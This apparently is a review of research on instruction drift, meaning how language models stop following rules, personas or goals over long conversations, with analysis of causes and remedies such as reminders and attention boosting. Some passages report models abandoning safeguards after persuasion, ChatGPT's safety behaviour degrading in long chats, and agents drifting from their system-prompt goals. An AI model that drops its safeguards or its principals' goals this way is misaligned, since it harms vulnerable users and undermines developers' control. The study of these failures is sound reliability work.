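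Gamage also condenses each decline into one number, the turn at which compliance crosses 50%. Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points was 53% at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, so a straight line between them gives

10 + 3 × (53 − 50)/(53 − 37) = 10.6

The 95% confidence interval runs from turn 5.0 to turn 16.7, so turn 10 is not a reliable limit for developers. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the trials without extra tools followed the same script with the temperature (the randomness setting) at zero. Thirty such trials may provide less information than 30 independent conversations.

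All eight rules concern format, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether compliance with a rule such as "never reveal a password" would decay at the same rate. In addition, the model read the rules from a file at turn 2. Models may give a file less weight than a system prompt, so the results might not apply to instructions from the developer.

### An instruction given once

*DIAL* (2026), a study of ways to control how strongly a model follows an instruction, found a much faster decline. The first user message told Gemma-2-9B to express a concept, such as "Shakespeare", and nine more requests followed without repeating it. Two other language models scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept. Over 100 concepts, the average score was 1.44 in the first reply, 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth. With no instruction, it was 0.16.

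The instruction had therefore lost about 60% of its effect by the second reply and nearly all of it by the tenth. The instruction came with the first request, and the model may have taken it to apply only to that request. This may explain such a sudden drop better than drift does. When every message repeated the instruction, the score was still 1.27 in the tenth reply, so the later requests did leave room for the concept.

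A small model can do much better with a rule that clearly covers the whole conversation. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the system prompt "answer only in French", and a user then asked in English for a story, one chapter at a time. Over eight exchanges, the French share of the replies fell from 90% to between 81% and 87%.

That average combines many conversations that didn't drift at all with a few that drifted a long way. Of the 32 conversations, 78% stayed in French throughout, so the later replies in the rest must have been only about 14–41% French. An average compliance curve would look the same if every reply were slightly less French, but that would be quite different for a user.

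Ma and Liu's models lost none of their facts or rules over far longer conversations, but the test mostly measured recall, and constant summaries repeated the facts. Ma and Liu also assumed that DeepSeek's context window could hold the whole conversation. If it couldn't, the model could still have copied the facts from its own recent summaries. The result is good evidence that models can carry information through a long and noisy chat, but weak evidence that they will keep obeying a rule that nobody mentions again.

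### When the task arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured a different effect that people often confuse with drift. The researchers split each of 600 tasks, including coding, mathematics and summarising documents, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that the target is 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will give 3 hours and then have to revise that to 5.

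In more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they got a task in pieces than when they got it all at once. No model kept more than about two thirds of its score with the whole task, and strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as much as small ones.

Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces in one message, as a list. Scores were 95.1% of the original, so splitting up the wording did little harm in itself. The damage came from spreading the same information over several messages, which reduced the models' consistency more than their capability. Over ten attempts at each task, the score near the top of the range fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled.

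These results measure whether the model eventually solves a task as the user keeps adding information it needs, not whether it keeps following an early rule. The pattern also differs from gradual drift. When Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse with just two pieces, and further splitting made little difference.

### Changes of opinion

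A model's stated opinions, which it hasn't been told to keep, can also change during a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate another model or read about politics, and then asked again. The debates covered moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns.

Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after debating, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%. But debate changed about 40% of each model's actions, such as which tool it chose for a task. In the persuasion conversations, stated positions shifted early, while actions kept changing over time.

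Reading had a smaller effect. Models read texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, and the other five models changed between 6.7% and 18.4%. When the models did their own research on the web, no model changed more than 10.8% of its answers. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents mostly collect short excerpts and summaries.

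These percentages probably overstate how easily models change their minds on ordinary questions. For the safety requests, Geng and colleagues chose only cases in which one model had agreed to help and the other had refused. A model may also change its answer simply because someone asks again.

A model should sometimes change its opinion when given a good argument, but it should still follow a rule against bullet points when given a good argument for using them. The safety requests are closer to instruction drift, since a model that moves from refusing to helping may have abandoned a safeguard. But the percentages also include changes from helping to refusing, and Claude's refusals sometimes persuaded the other model that a request was harmful.

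### Safeguards in deployed chatbots

OpenAI publicly acknowledged this problem in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It wrote that its safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

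The safeguards come from training and may not appear in the context window, so this isn't instruction drift in the strict sense. The effect on the user is much the same, though, and the stakes are far higher than with bullet points. OpenAI didn't report how often this happened or after how many messages.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that an update cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI also put the updated model's reliability at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that its new mental health tests consist of deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

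OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further progress in long single conversations, where the aim was for the model to notice when something earlier changes the meaning of a later request. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting levels. If the 50% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

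OpenAI's figures suggest that long conversations have become safer, but they don't show how much models drift. Measuring the drift would require running the same test at several conversation lengths and comparing the results.

### Results by study

None of the experiments in the table includes the leading models of late 2026. *DIAL* and *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* both appeared in October 2026 but tested small models from 2024, and Gamage's trials ended in April 2026.

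| Study | Design | Length | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | System prompt, with a probe question at each round | 8 exchanges | LLaMA2-chat-70B, GPT-3.5 | Gradual fall in compliance |
| Gamage | Eight format rules in a file, tested with a request for a report | 5 to 25 exchanges | 12, with results by rule for 4 | Ban on bullet points: 73% to 20% in Mistral Large 3, no change in Gemma 4; most other prohibitions barely moved |
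| *DIAL* | Concept to express, given in the first message | 10 exchanges | Gemma-2-9B | Score from 1.44 to 0.20 out of 2 |
| *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* | System prompt to answer only in French | 8 exchanges | Qwen2.5-1.5B | French share from 90% to 81–87% |
| Ma and Liu | 12 facts or rules, with distracting text and constant summaries | 142 and 200 exchanges | GPT-4o, DeepSeek | No facts lost |
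| Laban and colleagues | Task revealed in pieces, scored on success | 2 or more exchanges | 15 | Scores 39% lower than with the whole task at once |
| Geng and colleagues | Opinions before and after debate or reading | 10 rounds, or up to 80,000 words | 4 for debate, 6 for reading | 24–55% of positions changed after debate, 7–27% after reading |

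## What causes instruction drift

A model that breaks a rule at message 40 usually still has the rule in its context window, so losing the text is usually not the cause. Researchers have suggested that the model may give the rule too little attention as the text grows, that other content may compete with the rule, or that the model may copy its own earlier lapses. They have also suggested that compliance may settle at an imperfect level. Experimenters can test these explanations by changing the conversation's length, its content or the model's earlier replies.

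### A shrinking share of attention

Suppose an instruction has 50 tokens and an attention head gives each of them 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. If there are *N* ordinary tokens in the rest of the text, then

share of the instruction = (50 × 20) / (50 × 20 + *N*)

Even when a model weights the instruction heavily, the instruction's share of attention falls as the chat gets longer, from 50% with 1,000 other tokens to 9% with 10,000 and 1% with 100,000.

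But the preference for instruction tokens could also grow as the text gets longer. Attention weights grow exponentially with scores, so 20 times the weight requires a score only 3.0 higher. To keep half the attention among 100,000 other tokens, each instruction token would need 2,000 times the weight, or a score 7.6 higher. A model could in principle learn to do this, so dilution is not inevitable.

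Li and colleagues (2024) measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 attention heads over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, whereas evenly spread attention would have made it fall a little with every new token. So the other speaker's text seems to lower the share more than the model's own text does. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, based on a simplified model in which the vectors of tokens the language model writes stay within a narrow cone and another speaker's tokens widen it. They found only that falling attention and drift occur together, and they call the causal link a hypothesis.

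*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* comes closer to a causal test. It compares a model's internal state after two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text. The difference shrinks roughly as *t*^(−α), where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. Evenly spread attention would give an α of 1, and trained models had values of about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond their first layers. If α is 0.6, about 25% of the difference remains after a tenfold increase in text and 6% after a hundredfold increase. Raising the prompt's attention scores enough to cancel the dilution of attention across the added text stopped the decay, at least in networks early in their training.

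The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Mildly boosting attention to the instructions, by an amount that grew with the length of the text, made models follow them better, though the models also began to echo the instructions. In conversations of several turns, the growing boost produced only a trend towards better compliance, and a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well. If dilution caused the drift, the growing boost should have worked better, because it gives the most help late in the conversation. Extra attention may simply help a model follow an instruction at any length.

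A message that draws more attention doesn't necessarily have more effect. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B a software tool that always failed. Once the model was stuck, it received one of five messages or none. With no message, it gave up in 8% of episodes. A first-person message of reassurance, with permission to stop, raised the rate to 36%. The same words in scrambled order left the rate at 8%, even though they drew more attention than the coherent version (0.55 against 0.43 on the researchers' measure).

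Scrambled words are a special case, because a model can attend to them heavily without getting an instruction from them. Santana and Vico also measured attention in only one layer of one small model, on a task that did not involve drift. Their result shows that attention to a message isn't enough to give it an effect, but an instruction could still have less effect when the model attends to it less.

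### Competing content

In the attention formula, dilution and competition are the same process with different scores. In the example with 1,000 other tokens, adding 50 tokens that each draw as much attention as an instruction token cuts the instruction's share from 50% to 33%, the same as adding 1,000 ordinary tokens.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested neutral filler and competing statements separately. Five small open models had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text. Neutral filler hardly affected accuracy in four of them, although only one of the four was tested with filler up to 32,000 tokens. When similar statements replaced the filler, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The drop came mainly from statements that gave the same item a different code. In shorter texts, statements about other items had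 little effect.

The share of attention left on the correct statement explained 35–58% of the variation in performance, while the length of the text explained at most 8%. In one model, performance barely declined until this share fell to about 35%, then dropped quickly. A threshold like this could make a model suddenly break a rule it had long followed. But Liu did not manipulate attention, and the share of attention explained only 2–10% of the variation in texts without a rival code.

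Liu also casts doubt on the experiment in which Du and colleagues blocked attention to filler and still found a loss of accuracy. Blocking attention to 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered one model's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it at all. Blocking creates a long gap in the position numbers, which never occurs in training, and this gap may cause the loss. The original result is therefore weaker evidence against dilution than it seemed. Length can still matter for some tasks. In one test, 4,096 tokens of blank padding lowered a model's accuracy on knowledge questions from 59.1% to 36.0%.

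Gamage ran the closest equivalent of this test for instructions. One version of the conversation included 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, averaging 482 tokens each. Another included 20 descriptions with the same structure but only neutral monitoring terms, averaging 620 tokens each. The cloud tools raised the share of reports that broke a rule by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage attributes 38% of the rise in Gemini, and none of the rise in Llama, to the amount of text rather than its content.

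These percentages are less certain than they look. Gamage chose the two models because the cloud tools had affected them most, so part of the measured effect was probably luck. A new version of the test would then have seemed less harmful regardless of its text. Each version also had only about 180 trials per model, which gives Llama's 7.3-point rise a standard error of about 4 points.

Gamage found that failures rose with the number of tokens but not the number of turns. This result doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content either, because much of the variation in length that was independent of the turn number came from the tool descriptions.

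The timing of the cloud tools' effect on Llama favours dilution. At turn 5, the tools raised its failure rate from 3% to 23%, but at turn 25 it was 47% with or without them. If dilution causes drift, the tools should have a bigger effect early on, when they lengthened the average conversation almost fivefold, from about 2,600 to 12,600 tokens, than at turn 25, when the conversation was already long. But dilution doesn't explain why the padding did less harm.

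It is also unclear how the tool descriptions compete with the rules. They don't contradict a ban on bullet points, and in Liu's experiment text that only resembled the target did little harm. The descriptions may make the conversation look more like technical documentation, where bullet points are common. Gamage favours attention dilution as the explanation but could not measure attention, because providers of commercial models don't reveal the attention weights.

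Extra turns may do little damage if they add nothing new. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a control in which the user made the whole request in the first turn and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. Models scored 0.734 in this control and 0.778 with a single turn. When users revised their requests over as many turns as the control, the score was 0.469. However, these scores measure task success, and the confirmations may have directed the models back to the request, so models could follow a formatting rule less reliably if nobody mentions it again.

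### Copying earlier replies

Every reply a model writes becomes an example for the next one. Gamage suggests that this might help a model keep following an instruction to include the right incident number, because the model can copy the number from earlier replies, but not an instruction to avoid bullet points, which leaves nothing to copy.

The wording of the rules complicates this explanation. The rule on lists in the policy file was "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", and the ban on the first person also came with a substitute, "this agent". A model that obeyed either rule could therefore leave examples in its replies to copy later. Yet compliance with the ban on bullet points collapsed in Mistral and Qwen, while the ban on the first person almost never failed.

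The closing audit tag is another difficult case. Gamage writes that the tag leaves no visible trace, but it appears in the text of every reply that includes it. Qwen still left it out of most reports. Copying could explain this if Qwen's early replies included the tag only some of the time, since it would then have examples of both kinds. Copying might also explain why Nemotron followed all three requirements better at turn 25 than at turn 5.

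If copying is responsible, individual conversations should be more consistent than the averages suggest, with some including the tag almost every time and others almost never. Gamage recorded compliance at every turn from the third onward and released the data, so other researchers could check this.

A simple model shows how copying can turn occasional slips into drift. Suppose that after a reply without bullet points, the next one has them 5% of the time, and after a reply with bullet points, the next one has them 90% of the time. If *x*ₙ is the share of conversations in which reply *n* complies, then

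*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.95 × *x*ₙ + 0.10 × (1 − *x*ₙ)

In this model, compliance starts at 100%, falls to 81% after five more replies and 73% after ten, and eventually levels off at 67%. It falls because one slip tends to be followed by another, even though the instruction never gets weaker.

Models seem to use their earlier replies as templates. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that as conversations grew, models gave more attention to their own replies and less to the system prompt. Each new token attended especially to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. Periodically deleting all but the latest exchange raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. This result doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because the deletion also removed the user's earlier messages and shortened the text.

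In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed only the model's earlier replies. They took 2,973 conversations in which a user had revealed a task in pieces, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the final message again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. In a smaller set of conversations, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The improvement was almost the same as with the single word (0.068 and 0.069), so shorter text probably didn't cause it.

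The average effect was small, but the edit had large effects in both directions. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It lowered scores for DeepSeek V3.2 and on coding tasks, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. Some of the improvements may have come from a second attempt, but in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edit did much better than regenerating the answer with the history unchanged.

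The researchers also replaced one reply at a time. How far a reply was from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to whether replacing it helped. In Qwen3-14B, the attention a reply received did not predict this either.

Other experiments also show that old replies can cause errors. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that deleting these replies raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points in all six models tested on questions about videos. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), past errors lead to new ones regardless of a model's size, but a thinking mode removes the effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models were better at sustaining a long series of steps when they saw only their most recent turns.

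*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that in real chats, one-sentence summaries of a model's earlier replies often worked as well as the full replies, or better. The full replies sometimes carried errors and habits of style into later replies. In one example, a user asked a model to switch data analysis methods, and the model kept a setting from the old method that caused a bug.

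Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested copying in agents that had a goal to maintain. Models from 2024 managed a simulated share portfolio. Their system prompt told them to minimise carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first until the portfolio reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the less fully most models returned to the original goal.

Replacing the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length led to much less drift in nearly every case, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. In another version, random text replaced the agents' messages and tool results, and drift increased with the number of these messages. This fits copying, but Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original drift were not significant. A history of random text could also disrupt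 a model in other ways.

Some apparent drift in this kind of task comes from an unclear goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini consistently kept to its goal when the system prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, but did not fully do so when the prompt left that requirement out.

None of these experiments shows how editing earlier replies affects compliance with a fixed formatting rule. Gamage proposed such a test but did not run it. An experimenter could take Mistral's conversations at turn 25, remove the bullet points from all its earlier replies, and ask for the report again. If compliance returned to its turn-5 level of 73%, copying would explain the decline. If it stayed near 20%, dilution or competing content would be a more likely cause.

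### Does drift level off?

Drift could stop growing for several reasons, and in the copying model it does so without any force that restores the original behaviour. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that such a force exists. They used GPT-4.1 as a standard of good behaviour and measured how far other models' predictions differed from its predictions at each turn. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. They describe its changes as

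*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, *g* is its systematic tendency to rise or fall, *η*ₜ is random variation and *δ*ₜ is the effect of a reminder. If *g* is negative when divergence is high and positive when it is low, the divergence should fluctuate around a stable level, *D*\*.

In one experiment, over eight turns, models had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers of shops and airlines. The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing.

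To look for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues regressed the change in divergence on its current level and interpreted a negative slope as a pull back towards *D*\*. But pure noise also gives a negative slope, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. If the divergence is a constant plus independent noise with variance σ², the expected slope is

covariance of (*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ) with *D*ₜ / variance of *D*ₜ = −σ² / σ² = −1

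The regression would also explain half of the variation in the changes (*R*² = 0.5). The table compares these values with the published fits.

| Series | Slope | *R*² | Estimated stable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | −1 | 0.5 | The average |
| GPT-4.1, no reminders | −0.957 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no reminders | −1.049 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reminders | −1.432 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
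| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | −1.007 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | −2.444 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

Without reminders, two of the three fits are almost exactly what noise would produce. The regression can also indicate a restoring force when drift never stops growing. If the divergence rose by half a standard deviation of the noise at every turn, the expected slope over eight turns would still be about −0.5.

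The fits with reminders have further problems. Llama 3.1 70B's estimated stable level of divergence rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues report a consistent fall. Llama 3.1 8B's level did fall, but its slope of −2.444 implies an unstable process. If divergence were 1 point above the supposed stable level, it would be 1.4 points below it the next turn and 2.1 points above it the turn after.

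The paper also gives a limit on how far the divergence can be from its stable level:

|*D*ₜ − *D*\*| ≤ *λ*^*t* × |*D*₀ − *D*\*| + (*ε* − *δ̄*) / (1 − *λ*)

where *λ* is between 0 and 1, *ε* is the largest possible noise and *δ̄* is the average strength of the reminders. Dongre and colleagues say that reminders shift the level downwards when *δ̄* is greater than *ε*. But the last term is then negative, and a distance can't be. With *λ* = 0.5, *ε* = 1 and *δ̄* = 2, the limit approaches −2.

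The formula fails because it subtracts the reminders from the noise. In a linear version of the model, constant reminders lower the stable level by *δ̄*/(1 − *λ*), which is 4 in this example. In the long run, the noise can move the divergence at most *ε*/(1 − *λ*), or 2, from the new level.

Drift may still level off. Average compliance can't fall below zero, and Mistral's use of bullet points rose more slowly after turn 13. But a stable distance from GPT-4.1 is not the same as stable compliance, because a model could differ from GPT-4.1 by the same amount at every turn. In the rewriting task, the user's requests also conflicted with the original instructions, so some of the change may have come from following those requests.

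A better test would start some conversations with edited histories full of compliant replies and others with edited histories full of violations. If a restoring force exists, the two groups should converge. Copying would make them converge slowly.

### Remembering to act

Most drift experiments, unlike persuasion experiments, include no later message that argues against the first. A model that starts using bullet points when a user asks it to continue an investigation hasn't obviously been persuaded of anything. Persuasion is a better parallel when later messages conflict with the instruction, as in Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task.

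When nothing opposes the rule, prospective memory is a closer parallel. This is remembering to do something at the right moment, such as giving a colleague a message when they arrive. In a typical experiment, people work on a main task and have to press a key whenever a certain word appears. They may fail to press it even though they can repeat the instruction afterwards, and they fail more often when the main task is demanding.

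In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) looked for the same pattern in three language models. Each prompt contained a formatting rule, and some also contained another task. Adding five maths problems reduced compliance with the rule from 86–89% to 67–72%. These were single prompts, so the models had no earlier replies to copy.

Rules about the end of a reply were among the most vulnerable. Adding one maths problem lowered compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points in the other two models, while compliance with bans on particular words hardly fell. Mittal suggests this is because a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase matters only once, after a lot of other text.

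This seems to contradict Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. But Gamage's audit tag also had to come at the end, and Qwen and Nemotron had more trouble with it overall than with any other requirement. Models may also follow requirements better in conversations because they can copy from their earlier replies, which they couldn't do in Mittal's prompts.

Mittal's design may exaggerate how often models fail to follow closing-phrase rules, because the maths problem came after the original request. A model could end an essay with the right phrase, then solve the problem and fail the test because the phrase was no longer last. Each type of rule also had only six examples, so the differences between types are rough estimates.

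In 1996, John Duncan and colleagues described a related failure called goal neglect, in which people disregard a requirement they understand and remember. Their participants watched pairs of characters appear side by side and read aloud the letters on one side. Later in the trial, a plus or minus sign showed which side to read next. Some people ignored the sign, although they could explain afterwards what it meant. Neglect was more common in people with low scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and in patients with frontal lobe damage.

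Goal neglect fits the models that correctly restated a research brief while breaking its constraints. It fits gradual drift less well, because people can neglect a requirement from the beginning. GPT-4o-mini, which broke at least one of Gamage's rules in every report, may fit better than Mistral, whose compliance declined.

One proposed link between the human and model failures is executive control, the ability to focus harder on a task as distractions increase. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites Patel and colleagues (2026), who argue that the transformer attention mechanism fundamentally lacks this ability. Even if they are right, drift isn't inevitable, since Gemma 4 31B is a transformer and hardly drifted in Gamage's tests.

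An experimenter could separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of conversation length by giving models easy and difficult requests both early and late in a conversation. If difficulty causes the failures, difficult requests should produce violations even at turn 5, and easy ones should produce few at turn 25. Gamage asked for the same detailed report at every depth, and compliance with the ban on bullet points still fell in Mistral and Qwen. Difficulty alone can't easily explain that decline, although later reports may have been harder because they had more of the investigation to cover.

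## What keeps an early instruction in force

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire looked for ways to protect a belief before anyone attacked it. He chose beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal, because the people who hold them have never had to defend them. Some participants read arguments for the belief, and others read a few arguments against it, each followed by a refutation. When McGuire then attacked the belief, the second group held on to it better, even if the attack used arguments the refutations had not covered. He called this inoculation because a weak dose of the opposing case seemed to prompt people to build defences, as a vaccine does.

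Inoculation has a moderate effect on average. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 54 tests, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that it increased resistance to later persuasion by 0.43 standard deviations compared with no treatment, and by 0.22 compared with supporting arguments alone.

The protection also wears off. In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues had people play an online game that teaches the tricks used in misinformation, then asked them to judge news headlines. The benefit lasted at least three months in people who took regular tests, which seem to have worked as boosters, but was no longer significant after two months in people who didn't. In 2025 Maertens and colleagues reported five more experiments with 11,759 people. The effect of inoculation by text or video could last a month, while the game's effect faded sooner. Booster sessions that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened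 the fading protection.

Memory seems to matter more here than in the persuasion experiments, where recall of the arguments hardly predicted opinion. This is probably because these participants had to remember a technique and apply it to new headlines, which is closer to following a rule than to holding an opinion.

Inoculation itself is of limited use against instruction drift, because it prepares people for an attack and most drift happens without one. A developer could still try it where attacks are likely, by describing in the system prompt the arguments that users may make for breaking a rule. Boosters are more relevant because they don't require an opponent, and their equivalent in a chat is a reminder of the instruction.

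### Reminding a model of its role

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published in September 2026, compares several kinds of reminder across 1,200 conversations. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The system prompt described frequent symptoms in half the conversations and occasional symptoms in the rest. DeepSeek played the friend, and each speaker had 14 turns per conversation.

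After every four turns, the same four models acted as judges. They saw only those turns and rated each of 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, meaning the students had almost stopped showing the symptoms they were supposed to have.

There were three kinds of reminder. The first restated the whole persona, and the second was a fixed two-sentence message telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short correction that named the behaviour to change. The correction might tell the student to lose track of a question halfway through. The first two kinds came either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The third came only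 when the score had moved that far.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in total fall | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 20% | 22% |
| Two sentences | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 20% | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 34% | 35% |
| Whole persona | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 33% | 38% |
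| Named behaviour | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 61% | 87% |

The last column, the study's main result, comes from a statistical model of the scores from turn 8 onwards. In that model, the total score fell by 2.39 points per rating without reminders and by 0.32 with corrections that named the behaviour. The reduction in the overall fall is smaller because, without reminders, the score lost roughly 8 of its 20 points before turn 8, when no reminder had yet appeared.

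Reminders triggered by drift, which can come only after the behaviour has changed, worked no better than reminders on a fixed schedule. The two differed by only 0.11 points per rating (p = .77). The typical conversation triggered four or five of the fixed-content reminders, compared with three on the schedule.

Restating the whole persona worked better overall than the two-sentence reminder (p = .008), but the difference was not significant for either version of the persona alone. For the student with occasional symptoms, the short reminder was not clearly better than no reminder. Pointing back to an instruction may be enough for striking instructions but not for subtle ones.

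Both kinds of reminder wore off fast. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by 0.55 points on average after a short reminder and rose by 0.82 after a full restatement. Over intervals with no reminder, it fell by about 5 points, though those intervals include the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast. The software deleted each reminder after the next reply, so any lasting benefit had to come through that reply. If models copy their earlier replies, one good reply was apparently not enough to outweigh the others.

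The 87% needs more caution than the other figures. The correction differed from the other reminders in several ways that the experiment didn't test separately: it used recent ratings, it fitted the current conversation, and a second model wrote it. The same 18 symptoms also guided the corrections and measured their success, so the corrections may have taught the student to display whatever the judges were counting. The target was the model's own behaviour in the first four turns, which may not have matched the persona.

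The study used only models as judges and covered one kind of persona in one setting. A real student would not show the same number of symptoms in every four messages, so part of the decline may reflect an ordinary change of subject. Still, the specific correction's advantage fits the distinction between recalling a rule and applying it, which *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also draws.

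### How often to repeat an instruction

Dongre and colleagues, whose equilibrium model of drift has serious problems, also tested reminders. In simulations of shop and airline customers, they restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6–12%, and another model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals and profiles rose by 16–27%. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate the benefit.

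A second set of results in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the first. In the second set, the divergence of Llama 3.1 8B is 0.42 without reminders and 0.29 with them, but in the first it is 5.8 and 5.4. The ratings also start from 4.1 out of 5 in one set and 2.8 in the other. Results were better with reminders in both sets, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

*DIAL* provides the strongest evidence for frequent repetition, from a test of how long a model keeps expressing a concept. By the tenth reply, an instruction repeated in every message kept 87% of its initial effect, while one given once kept about 3%. Repetition also makes clear that the instruction applies beyond the first request.

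Between these extremes, more reminders may bring only small gains. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* includes an extra comparison of three scheduled reminders with five. Going from three to five reduced the average fall per rating from 2.66 to 2.40 points with the short reminder and from 2.19 to 2.12 with the full persona.

None of these experiments included a neutral interruption of the same length, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from the content of the reminder. Repeating a 50-token rule in 100 messages adds 5,000 tokens, which is little in a window of a million. Repeating a long policy document would take up much more of the window, so a developer might restate only the rules that the model tends to break. Gamage argues that these are the prohibitions, though most of them held without reminders.

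### Strengthening the system prompt inside the model

If drift comes from a falling share of attention, a developer with access to the model's internals could raise the share directly. Li and colleagues proposed a method called split-softmax, which changes the attention weights each time the model computes them. If the system prompt would normally get a share π of a head's attention, it gets

new share = π^*k*

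where *k* is between 0 and 1, and the rest of the text divides up what remains. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. No retraining is needed.

The method slows the decline, so a tenfold drop in the original share becomes roughly a threefold drop. The formula has no minimum, although *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes it as guaranteeing one. If the original share falls to 0.01%, the new one falls to 1%.

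Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-chat-70B with five system prompts. Because this kind of change can damage a model's other abilities, they also gave the model questions from a broad multiple-choice exam and compared methods that lowered exam accuracy by the same amount. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages did, without using up context.

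Split-softmax did well on average over the conversation, but it did better than repetition in the early rounds and worse in the later ones. A remedy for drift should help most late in a conversation, so split-softmax may mainly make the model follow instructions more strongly from the start. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports a similar result, in which a constant boost to attention worked as well as one that grew with the text.

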